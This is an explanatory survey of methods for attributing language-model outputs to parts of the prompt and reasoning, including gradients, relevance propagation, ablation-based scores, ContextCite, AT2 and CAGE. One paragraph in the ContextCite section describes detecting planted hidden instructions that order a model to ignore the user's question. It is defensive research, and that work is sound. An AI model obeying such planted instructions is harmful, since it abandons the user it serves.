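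Information also travels through many layers, and through parts of the network other than attention. A common remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace indirect routes back to the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that rollout still ignores the value vectors and feed-forward layers. The paper also cites earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well after researchers replaced the learned attention with fixed patterns. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add that changing the attention weights often has little effect on the prediction.

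Even so, raw attention sometimes ranks words well. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ran deletion tests on three classification datasets with the language model Mistral 7B, and last-layer attention had the best average of the nine methods. The words a model attends to are often words it uses, but the weights alone can't show when they are, so checking an attention map requires changing the input. The same is true of the cross-attention maps of image generators.

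### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target logit and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the governing principle as conservation, meaning that the contributions in every layer sum to the logit. For an ordinary linear layer, the usual rule is

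$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what unit i contributes to unit j in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that j has already received. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. In practice, a small extra term in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Attention needs another rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the values. An early version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, from 2024, assigns half to each. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, the step that turns raw attention scores into weights, to the vectors that determined those scores. A word can therefore receive credit for directing the model's attention to another word, which an attention map doesn't show. *Transformer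 Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an implementation of AttnLRP that multiplies the input by a modified gradient and needs only one backward pass.

Splitting relevance in half makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues demonstrate with the product of 2, 3 and 4. The result is 24 whether a program multiplies the first two numbers first or the last two, but the relevance scores differ. The Integrated Gradients row in the table follows from that method's formula with a baseline of zero.

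| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, computed as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance, computed as $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Setting one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Setting one input to zero gives the same scores for both programs, but the scores add up to 72, so that method isn't complete. Relevance propagation is complete but depends on how a programmer wrote the calculation. A study by You and colleagues confirmed this problem in a small network without softmax. In standard attention, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so a programmer can't regroup them as freely. It is still unclear how much the flaw matters in a large language model.

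You et al. also compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with the effect of removing one word at a time from the input of BERT, a transformer they had trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. CP-LRP agreed with word removal better than AttnLRP did, mainly because it skips the softmax in the middle and later layers. AttnLRP did better on insertion and deletion tests. These results concern a classifier, so they don't settle which rule is better for generated text.

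### HETA: attention, curvature and masking combined

Pramanik and colleagues argue that gradients miss too much and propose a method with three components, Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA). The score of token i for a given target token is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

- $M_i$ measures attention-value flow. It follows attention from token i through the layers to the target position, taking account of the size of the value vectors, and sums to 1 over all tokens.
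- $S_i$ measures curvature, or how fast the gradient itself changes when the token's embedding shifts. It comes from the second derivatives of the target's log-probability, which form a matrix known as the Hessian. The full matrix is too large to compute, so HETA estimates the relevant part using random vectors.
- $I_i$ measures the masking loss. HETA masks the token, runs the model again and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token distributions, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart.

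Pramanik and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5. If a token has a curvature of 0.4, a masking loss of 0.6 and a flow of 0.3, its score is 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.15. With a flow of 0.03, the score is only 0.015, so an error in the attention-based component can hide a token that masking shows to be important. Because all three components are non-negative, HETA can't identify words that made the target less likely.

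The argument for second derivatives is weaker than it first appears. One of the paper's examples is a function that stays at 0 until $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 2. At the input (0, 0), the gradient is zero, and so is the Integrated Gradients score from a baseline of (−1, −1), yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 changes the output. The second derivatives are also zero there, because the function is flat. The Integrated Gradients score is still correct, since it measures the change in output between baseline and input, and the output is the same at both. Second derivatives help where the gradient is zero but the function curves, such as at a peak. In the example f(x) = min(1, 2x), only the masking term could detect the influence of the input.

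The main test of HETA, Soft-NC, randomly blanks out words, removing higher-scored words more often, and measures how much the model's predictions change. With the model GPT-J on passages that test long-range links between words, HETA's reported score was 10.3, much higher than the 2.05 for the best of the nine other methods. However, Huang and Chan found that Soft-NC and its companion Soft-NS favour methods whose scores are high on average, because the scores determine how many words the test keeps or removes. In their trial, random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS, against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. They did not test HETA, so it isn't known how much of its lead comes from this bias.

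HETA's lead nearly disappears on an older deletion measure that Pramanik and colleagues also report for GPT-J. HETA scored 0.60, a 2024 method called GiLOT 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. Better support comes from an experiment in which they replaced the signals inside the network from individual tokens to the target position with signals from a reference run, and recorded how far the target's log-probability fell. HETA's ranking correlated with these effects at 0.78, compared with 0.49 for attention rollout and 0.41 for plain gradients. Without the attention-value flow, HETA's correlation dropped to 0.53, so that component seems to help.

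The paper also introduces a benchmark of 2,000 paragraphs, each joining an irrelevant piece of a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. One paragraph combines a story about a woman returning to her village with a passage explaining that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis takes place. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words needed for the answer, and the benchmark keeps only the words both marked. The alignment score is the share of attribution on those words minus the share on the story.

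Since the shares sum to 1, this score can't exceed 1. Yet the reported averages for HETA are all above 4, and several other methods also exceed 1. The paper doesn't mention any rescaling that would explain this, so the figures can't be read as shares of attribution. Even if it were scaled correctly, the score would measure plausibility more than faithfulness. A model that learned about photosynthesis in training may answer "leaves" without relying much on the passage, and a faithful map would then get a low score.

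### Two cheaper combinations

*Jacobian Scopes* keeps to a single backward pass and changes what the gradient is taken of. The model's last layer produces a vector y, from which it computes all the logits. The influence of token t is

$$\left\lVert v^{\mathsf{T}} J_t \right\rVert_2$$

where $J_t$ contains the derivatives of y with respect to the token's embedding, and v is a direction chosen by the analyst. If v is the direction for a particular word, the result is the plain gradient length for that word's logit. If v is the direction in which a small move changes the whole next-token distribution most, the score no longer depends on a target word. This suits translation, where several next words may be equally good.

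In the tests described earlier, the best of the three Scopes significantly outperformed the best of the older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The margins were often small, such as 1.32 against 1.28 for Llama 3.2 1B on word prediction. Integrated Gradients scored highest in one combination. More surprisingly, the versions that ignore the target word usually did at least as well as those aimed at it, even though the test measured that word's probability. The words that influence the whole distribution may largely be the same ones that support its most likely word.

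Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM uses gradients to correct attention weights. For each layer, it computes

$$H_i = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is a softened attention weight, $v_{ic}$ is entry c of the token's value vector, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the target logit with respect to entry c of the attention output. A token with a large attention weight but an irrelevant value vector therefore gets a low score. The maximum discards negative contributions, so Grad-ELLM, like HETA, gives only positive scores.

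On Huang and Chan's corrected measures, Grad-ELLM had the best average for finding words whose removal changes the prediction, although its lead on Mistral was only 0.520 to 0.517. For finding words that are enough to preserve the prediction, it beat only random scores and ReAGent, which replaces words with the help of a second model. Huang and Chan also used the same measures to choose Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each model and dataset, which gives it an advantage over competitors with default settings.

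### Costs, access and signs of a bad map

Huang and Chan timed several methods on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they included Value Zeroing, which blanks out token representations one at a time.

| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.31 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 |
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 |

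HETA's running time is harder to compare because Pramanik and colleagues used different models and hardware. They report about 20 minutes for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Approximating the second derivatives and processing the text in overlapping windows cut this by more than half, but slightly worsened the score on the deletion measure. All these times are for one target token or a short label, and a long answer needs a separate calculation for each token of interest.

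Access is often a bigger obstacle than time, since commercial interfaces usually hide the gradients and attention weights these methods need. Outsiders can study an open model instead, but its scores are not evidence about a commercial model.

Some warning signs are visible in a map without a full faithfulness test, such as a large share of the total score falling on the first token, punctuation or formatting markers. The first token's pull on attention, also seen in Nguyen's experiment, is known as an attention sink. *Jacobian Scopes* attributes the high scores of early tokens in a series of random numbers to this effect, since those numbers had little bearing on the next one. Punctuation can matter, as in the itinerary prompt that forbade commas. But if the same positions score highest for several unrelated prompts, the map mostly reflects how the model treats those positions in general.

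With Integrated Gradients, the analyst should also check the residual and repeat the run with more steps. If the residual shrinks, the first run was too coarse. If it stays large or jumps around, as it did on OLMoE, the path probably crosses abrupt switches, and the scores can't be read as shares of the logit.

Repeating the calculation with a second baseline, such as the average embedding instead of zeros, shows how much the ranking depends on the baseline. If the top-ranked words change, neither map is necessarily wrong, because the two baselines represent missing input differently. An analyst with no reason to prefer one baseline should report only the words that rank high under both.

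## Scoring the prompt by removing or replacing parts of it

Perturbation scores measure how probable the answer would have been without part of the prompt, such as a sentence. The meaning of "without" depends on which unit the analyst removes, what replaces it, and which other units are missing at the same time.

### Units, replacements and rescoring

For long prompts, the usual unit to remove or replace is the sentence, because a single token rarely means much by itself and a whole document may contain one relevant line among fifty. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) splits prompts into sentences with standard software. The news articles in its tests averaged 32 sentences, while the Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 and had up to 872.

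The simplest option is to delete the unit and join up the rest, but this can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Deleting "opened" from "It opened in 1931" leaves "It in 1931", and a fall in log-probability may then reflect the broken grammar more than the lost information. Deleting whole sentences keeps the grammar intact but can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to. If the sentence that names the museum is deleted, "It opened in 1931" could be about any building, so the naming sentence may get a high score even though it contains no date. For prompts made of several short documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping a document's title in place as long as any of its sentences remained.

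A fixed placeholder preserves the length of the text but may be unfamiliar to the model. A second model can instead fill the gap with a plausible word. The text then reads naturally, but the score reflects the difference between the original word and that particular substitute, as in the comparison of Palm Coast with Seattle. The second model may also restore the missing information. If it has to fill the gap in "The museum, founded and opened in 1931, has welcomed visitors since ...", it will probably write "1931", and removing the date will seem to have no effect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with the language model BERT and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

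After each change, the analyst feeds the model the new prompt followed by the original answer and computes the answer's log-probability. This takes a single pass through the model however long the answer is, because all the answer's tokens are already known. To explain one statement in a longer response, ContextCite scores only the tokens of that statement and keeps the earlier part of the response fixed.

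### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out removes each unit in turn and puts it back before removing the next. If N is the full set of units and f(S) is the log-probability of the answer when only the units in S are present, the score of unit i is

$$A_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The earlier museum example used this method. If the prompt states the opening date in two sentences, the answer "In 1931" might have a log-probability of −5 with neither sentence, −1 with either one alone and −0.8 with both. Leave-one-out then gives each sentence a score of only −0.8 − (−1) = 0.2, although removing both would cut the answer's probability from 0.45 to less than 0.01. An irrelevant sentence that scored 0.3 would rank above both.

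The Shapley value avoids this by also measuring what a unit adds when other units are absent. For d units, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the units in which exactly the units in S come before i. Two sentences have two orderings, and in both, the sentence that comes first raises the log-probability from −5 to −1, a gain of 4, and the other raises it to −0.8, a gain of 0.2. Each sentence comes first in one ordering and last in the other, so each has a Shapley value of (4 + 0.2) / 2 = 2.1. The two values sum to 4.2, the full rise from −5 to −0.8.

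Both 0.2 and 2.1 are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.2 is the effect of deleting only one of the sentences, while the 2.1 is each sentence's equal share of the credit for everything the pair contributed. Testing whether the answer depends on the date being in the prompt at all requires treating the two sentences as one unit, which scores 4.2.

The opposite problem arises when units matter only together. Suppose one sentence says the museum opened the year the bridge was finished, and another says the bridge was finished in 1931. The model needs both sentences to work out when the museum opened.

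| | Same fact twice | Two halves of one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with neither | −5 | −5 |
| With either one alone | −1 | −5 |
| With both | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Shapley value of each | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Here leave-one-out credits each sentence with the whole effect, so the scores add up to 8.4, twice the actual change. The Shapley values are the same in both columns, so they can't distinguish sentences that duplicate each other from sentences that are both needed. Computing both kinds of score reveals the difference, because a leave-one-out score far below the Shapley value suggests that other units can replace this one, and a score far above it suggests that the unit relies on others.

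Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for long prompts because they require scoring every subset of the sentences. A prompt of 50 sentences has 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At a tenth of a second per scoring, that would take more than three million years. Leave-one-out takes only 51 scorings for the same prompt, one for the full prompt and one for each removal.

Even 51 scorings can be too many when the model is large and the prompt is long. *AttriBoT* (2024) presents several ways of approximating leave-one-out with less computation. One is to compute the scores on a smaller model, but the smaller that model is, the less its scores match those of the model under study.

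### A linear model of the removals

ContextCite removes many sentences at once and fits a simple formula to the results. It represents each changed prompt by a list v, with a 1 for every sentence kept and a 0 for every sentence removed. Each sentence has an even chance of removal. The model rescores the answer for each changed prompt, and ContextCite converts the resulting probability p to g = log(p / (1 − p)), which, unlike a probability, can take any value. It then finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

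$$\sum_k \Big(g(v_k) - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where k runs over the changed prompts. The weights are the attribution scores. The first term penalises poor predictions, and the other, known as a LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero.

The penalty makes the method practical by reducing the number of removals, or ablations, it needs. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the prompt contained 98 sentences and ContextCite used only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but LASSO can approximate them if only a few sentences matter. To check whether this condition holds, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. Few sentences were usually relevant, even in long prompts.

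ContextCite was tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. Another tested whether the scores predicted the effects of new random ablations. It added up the scores of the remaining sentences and compared the totals with the actual probabilities. With scores computed from 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention and semantic similarity. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

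A linear formula assumes that the effects of sentences add up. In the Antarctica example they nearly did, since the effect of removing the two most important sentences together was about the sum of their separate effects. The effects don't add up when two sentences state the same fact. Fitting the formula to all four cases in the museum example, without the penalty, gives each sentence a weight of about 2.4 on ContextCite's scale, but the formula's prediction is off by about 1 in each case. The analyst can detect this error by testing the formula on ablations that it wasn't fitted to.

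*AttriBoT* describes ContextCite's linear model as an approximation to leave-one-out. That is reasonable when the sentences' effects are additive, but here the model's weights behave more like Shapley values. ContextCite removes about half the sentences in each ablation, so both copies of the date are missing in a quarter of the ablations, and the weights reflect how much the answer depends on them. But a prompt missing half its sentences is less like the prompt the user wrote.

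A high ContextCite score means that a sentence led the model to make a statement, whether or not the sentence supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false as a result, that sentence should score high, but a search for supporting evidence would find nothing.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to look for hidden instructions planted in a prompt, such as an order to ignore the user's question. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one miss, the planted text was meant to stop Phi-3-mini from summarising an article about the town of Tupper Lake, New York, but the top score went to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise the article even without the planted text, so the sentence about the protester probably did cause the refusal.

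### Learning from removals once

ContextCite requires new ablations for every statement. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method meant to do the computationally heavy part only once per model. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights, and some heads' weights reflect the information the model uses more accurately than others'. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

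Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. The score of source i, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$A_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i)$$

where $a_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that the explained statement pays to the source through head h of layer l, and $\theta_{lh}$ is that head's coefficient. Training uses random ablations in which a mask hides tokens from the model's attention instead of deleting them. The training program adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with the answer's probability, on the same scale that ContextCite uses.

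Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 passes through the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. AT2 therefore uses less compute in total than fitting a new linear model from 32 ablations each time once it has explained roughly 2,000 statements. ContextCite is the better choice for explaining a single answer.

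AT2 performed about as well as linear models fitted to many ablations of each example, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. This held on Phi-3.5-mini too, where average attention performed poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task at hand. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 on questions that require facts from two passages. The model's answers improved when they removed the passages with low AT2 scores and had it answer again.

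AT2's success doesn't make raw attention a good explanation. AT2 learns its coefficients from ablations, and the tests also measure success by ablation. If hiding tokens makes the model behave strangely, AT2 learns to predict that behaviour. AT2 also needs access to the model's attention weights, so it works only with open models.

### Replacements from a second model

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, address the problem of broken text by filling the gaps with words from RoBERTa, a model trained to guess missing words. ReAGent starts with random scores for the tokens in a prompt. It picks 30% of the tokens at random, replaces them with RoBERTa's guesses, and measures how far the probability of the next token falls. If the fall is Δp, each replaced token's running score changes by

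$$\log \frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$$

and every other token's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A fall of 0.6 adds about 1.39 to the replaced tokens and takes 1.39 from the rest. Each round blames or clears a whole group, so an unimportant token can gain credit because an important one was replaced alongside it. Over many random groups, such errors should mostly cancel.

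The process stops when removing the prompt's least important tokens (70% of its tokens by default) still leaves the original next token among the model's three most probable. ReAGent averages three runs to reduce the effect of the random choices.

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. One test used prompts such as a story that mentions Tennessee and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city," which GPT-2 continues with "Nashville". On these prompts, ReAGent scored 5.4 on the Soft-NC measure and the next-best method, Integrated Gradients, scored 1.9, where each figure is the logarithm of the ratio to a random score. But Soft-NC is one of the two measures that Huang and Chan later found to be biased, so ReAGent's lead is only weak evidence that it works better.

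The natural replacements mainly saved time. With the smallest GPT-2 model tested, ReAGent needed an average of 244 rounds using words from RoBERTa and 4,041 using random words. Random words gave higher Soft-NC scores on all six models and mixed results on the companion measure, Soft-NS. Soft-NC is unreliable, so this doesn't show that random words are better, but the experiment gives little reason to think that natural ones make the attribution scores more faithful.

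### From sentences down to words

Scoring every word of a long document takes a lot of computation, most of which goes to passages that don't matter. MExGen, the framework from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores sentences first and then splits only the high-scoring ones into smaller units. For summaries, it splits up to three of the top sentences into phrases, using a program that analyses grammar. For questions about a short passage, it splits the top sentence into words. The other sentences stay whole, so the final scores cover units of different sizes.

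This search can miss redundant information before it reaches the level of words. If two sentences repeat a fact and each gets a low score, MExGen splits neither. Whether that happens depends on the scoring algorithm, and MExGen offers three:

- Leave-one-out, as described above.
- L-SHAP, which estimates a Shapley value by removing a unit along with at most two others, chosen from the two units on either side of it.
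- C-LIME, which fits a linear model like LIME's but removes no more than three units at a time and uses about ten changed prompts per unit.

These limits keep the number of model runs proportional to the number of units, and keep the changed prompts close to the original. They also make redundancy harder to detect. If two copies of a fact are more than two units apart, L-SHAP never removes both when scoring either one. C-LIME can remove both at any distance, but in a prompt of 50 sentences, only about one in 400 of its three-sentence removals would include both copies.

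Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these algorithms with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software library's standard method for text, which scores clusters of tokens. In a deletion test, they removed up to 20% of the tokens and measured the area under the curve showing how far the output moved from the original. Higher figures are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
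|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a passage, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME was best or tied for best in four of the five rows, though its margins over L-SHAP were mostly small. PartitionSHAP scored lower despite having at least as many model runs available, but it beat leave-one-out on both tasks with Flan-UL2, a model that Monteiro Paes and colleagues could access only through an interface. For that model, the algorithms had to score each removal by how similar the new summary was to the original.

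The 88 machine-learning practitioners surveyed also compared the highlighted maps. They judged C-LIME significantly better than L-SHAP at explaining how the model had produced a summary, and they preferred it. No other difference between algorithms was significant. More participants preferred maps that included phrases (56%) than maps of sentences alone (44%), but that difference could be due to chance. The automated test had found little difference between C-LIME and L-SHAP, which suggests that participants were responding to how the maps looked.

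### Models behind an interface

When a commercial model returns only text, the analyst has to compare newly generated answers, which vary by chance, instead of rescoring a fixed one. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare whole sets of answers. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces each word with its nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar embeddings. It draws several answers to the original prompt and to each changed one, and a separate model turns every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The score is the energy distance between the two sets of vectors:

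$$E = 2A - B - C$$

A is the average distance between answers from different sets, while B and C are the average distances between answers within each set. If A is 0.5 and B and C are both 0.3, the score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the swap has no effect, all three averages are about equal and the score is near zero. The method also computes a p-value, the probability of a score at least this large if the swap had no effect.

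This sampling takes a lot of compute. For example, a 100-word prompt would need 10,020 answers if each word had five neighbours and we sampled 20 answers per prompt, including the original. The score is also narrower than a removal score because it measures only the effect of swapping a word for a similar one. Replacing "physician" with "doctor" may change nothing, even if the model relies heavily on the sentence that contains it.

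Rauba and colleagues applied the method to a prompt asking for treatment advice. None of the five highest-scored words had a statistically significant effect, which they take as a sign that the model was stable. They also compared how seven models ranked the words and found little agreement. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. They attribute this to different models being sensitive to different words. But when most effects are too small to distinguish from chance, as in the medical example, the rankings will disagree even if the models behave alike. Rauba and colleagues also found that the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fluctuated when they drew few answers and stabilized as they drew more.

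The method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* moves the cost to an earlier stage. It trains a network to assign a number, called energy, to a prompt and a response, with low energy for pairs that fit together. The training examples set real responses against ones from people or other models, and parts of a response against parts that belong to different prompts. A smaller network, the interpreter, then learns to choose prompt sentences by minimising

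$$E(x_S, y_T) - E(x_{\text{rest}}, y_T) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

Here $y_T$ is the part of the response to explain, $x_S$ the selected sentences and $x_{\text{rest}}$ the others. Each $m_i$ is between 0 and 1 and shows how strongly the interpreter selects sentence $i$, so the last term discourages the interpreter from selecting every sentence. After training, producing an explanation takes one run of this small network.

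The scores are observational because, in the basic version, the network gets no data on what the model writes when a sentence is missing. A sentence on the right topic may therefore score high even if it had no effect on the model's output. An optional training stage sends shortened prompts to the model and trains the network on the replies, which brings the method closer to a removal test but requires more paid calls.

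Shilpika and colleagues also treat the model as a black box, but their method needs the probability of every possible next token, which in practice usually means running the model locally. Their score depends on the answer's average probability when one prompt token is unknown. That average is harder to compute than it sounds, because a language model predicts a token only from the text before it, while the text after the gap also limits what could fill it. Bayes' rule combines the two:

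$$B(t) \propto p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i},\, t)\; p(t \mid x_{<i})$$

B(t) is the probability that token t fills position i, and $x_{<i}$ and $x_{>i}$ are the parts of the prompt before and after that position. The method then rescores the answer with each vocabulary token in that position and sums the results, weighted by B(t). Ungrammatical substitutes get almost no weight, which largely avoids the problem of broken text. But a 30-token prompt and a 50,000-token vocabulary would require 1.5 million scorings. Shilpika and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by limiting the sum to the most probable substitutes.

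They tested the method on seven short prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. On four measures of faithfulness, it usually did better than five other methods or came close to the best of them, though seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking. One prompt, labelled "Passage", contained a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched, and a small Llama model gave the year in a garbled reply. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favoured a token that would have fitted the word "Sentence", so they changed the label to "Sentence". The reply then began with a clear "The answer is 1997" but still went on to discuss grammar.

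Redundancy is a problem for this method too. If the museum prompt gives the opening year twice and one "1931" is treated as unknown, the other makes "1931" by far the most likely substitute. The average then hardly differs from the answer's original probability, so each copy of the date scores close to zero.

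## Tracing influence through text the model has already written

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The direct influence of a prompt sentence is its effect on the answer with the reasoning held fixed. The sentence can also influence the answer indirectly, by shaping an early reasoning step that then shapes the answer. If an analyst targets only the answer and holds the reasoning fixed, the methods in the previous two sections measure only direct influence.

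Suppose the question in the museum example is what three tickets cost, and the model writes "Entry costs nine euros. Three tickets cost 27 euros." When the model gets to "27", the price is already in its own text. Removing the price from the prompt and rescoring "27" may then change the score very little, even though the model got the price from the prompt.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this effect in a pilot study of a single prompt, which the language model Qwen3 8B answered with and without reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. Of the prompt tokens containing the necessary facts, 26% ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by attribution when the model answered immediately, but less than 10% did when it reasoned first. This ranking excluded the model's own tokens,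 so ignoring the reasoning's scores doesn't solve the problem.

Scoring the whole passage, including the reasoning, doesn't isolate a prompt sentence's influence on the answer either, because it counts that sentence's influence on every generated sentence equally, even on a digression that had no effect on the answer.

### Adding up the paths

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the term "row attribution" for the usual practice of adding up the direct scores of the prompt and discarding those of the generated text. Their framework, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), uses both:

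1. A base method, such as Integrated Gradients or sentence removal, scores each generated sentence against everything before it, including earlier generated sentences. The scores form a table with one row per generated sentence.
2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero.
3. It divides each row by its total, so that the row sums to 1.
4. It follows every path from the prompt to the answer, multiplies the shares along each path, and adds up the results.

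In an invented example, the prompt has three sentences (p1, p2 and p3), and the model writes a reasoning sentence (g1) and an answer (g2). The raw scores are:

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | g1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | |
| g2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 3.0 |

After the second and third steps, g1 draws 0.8 from p1 and 0.2 from p2, while g2 draws 0.1 from p1, 0.3 from p2 and 0.6 from g1. Sentence p2 has a higher direct score for the answer than p1, 0.3 to 0.1. But p1 also influences the answer through g1, which adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, for a total of 0.58. The same route adds only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to p2, for a total of 0.42, so p1 now ranks above p2.

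Longer texts have too many paths to list, but a matrix formula adds them all up:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

A is the scaled table, extended to a square with a row of zeros for each prompt sentence, and I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct links, A² the paths with two links, A³ those with three, and so on. The series ends because each sentence depends only on earlier ones. In the answer's row of Y, the entries for the prompt sum to 1 because every path leads back to the prompt. Once Y is computed, the analyst can explain any other generated sentence by reading that sentence's row.

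Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single token, but taken literally it includes only paths of one or two links, so the matrix formula is the one to implement.

### Does adding the paths help?

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on two Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion). In one test, they inserted the sentence "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of school-level maths problems. They scored this test by attribution coverage, the fraction of real sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. With four real sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence counts if it receives between 12.5% and 37.5%.

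CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average improvement was 40%. The gains varied greatly by base method, as the results for the two larger models show. Context Length Probing replaces a sentence and measures the change in the whole next-token distribution, while the method in the last row measures only the change in the output's log-probability.

| Base method | Llama 8B, direct | Llama 8B, CAGE | Qwen 8B, direct | Qwen 8B, CAGE |
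|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.406 | 0.399 |
| Context Length Probing | 0.441 | 0.502 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.250 | 0.436 |
| Replacing one sentence | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.230 | 0.425 |

Coverage for the two gradient-based methods hardly changed on these models, although it rose by 7% to 20% on the smaller ones. On Llama 8B, the methods initially performed so poorly that adding up paths couldn't make up for it. On Qwen 8B, direct Integrated Gradients had better coverage than any version of CAGE.

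Coverage also favors explanations that spread credit almost evenly over the sentences a person would need. But a model may rely much more on one number than another, and a map that shows this accurately would then score lower.

The deletion tests, which replaced whole prompt sentences, avoid this assumption. CAGE beat direct scoring in all 40 comparisons on the maths problems, by 16% on average. With the two larger models, it also did better in all 40 comparisons on two other tasks, answering questions that take several steps and listing three facts from a set of nine. The average gain there was 11%. Some gains were tiny, such as from 0.185 to 0.184 on the fact-listing task, where a lower score is better. The largest gains were again mostly with ReAGent and sentence replacement.

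### Tracing long answers at lower cost

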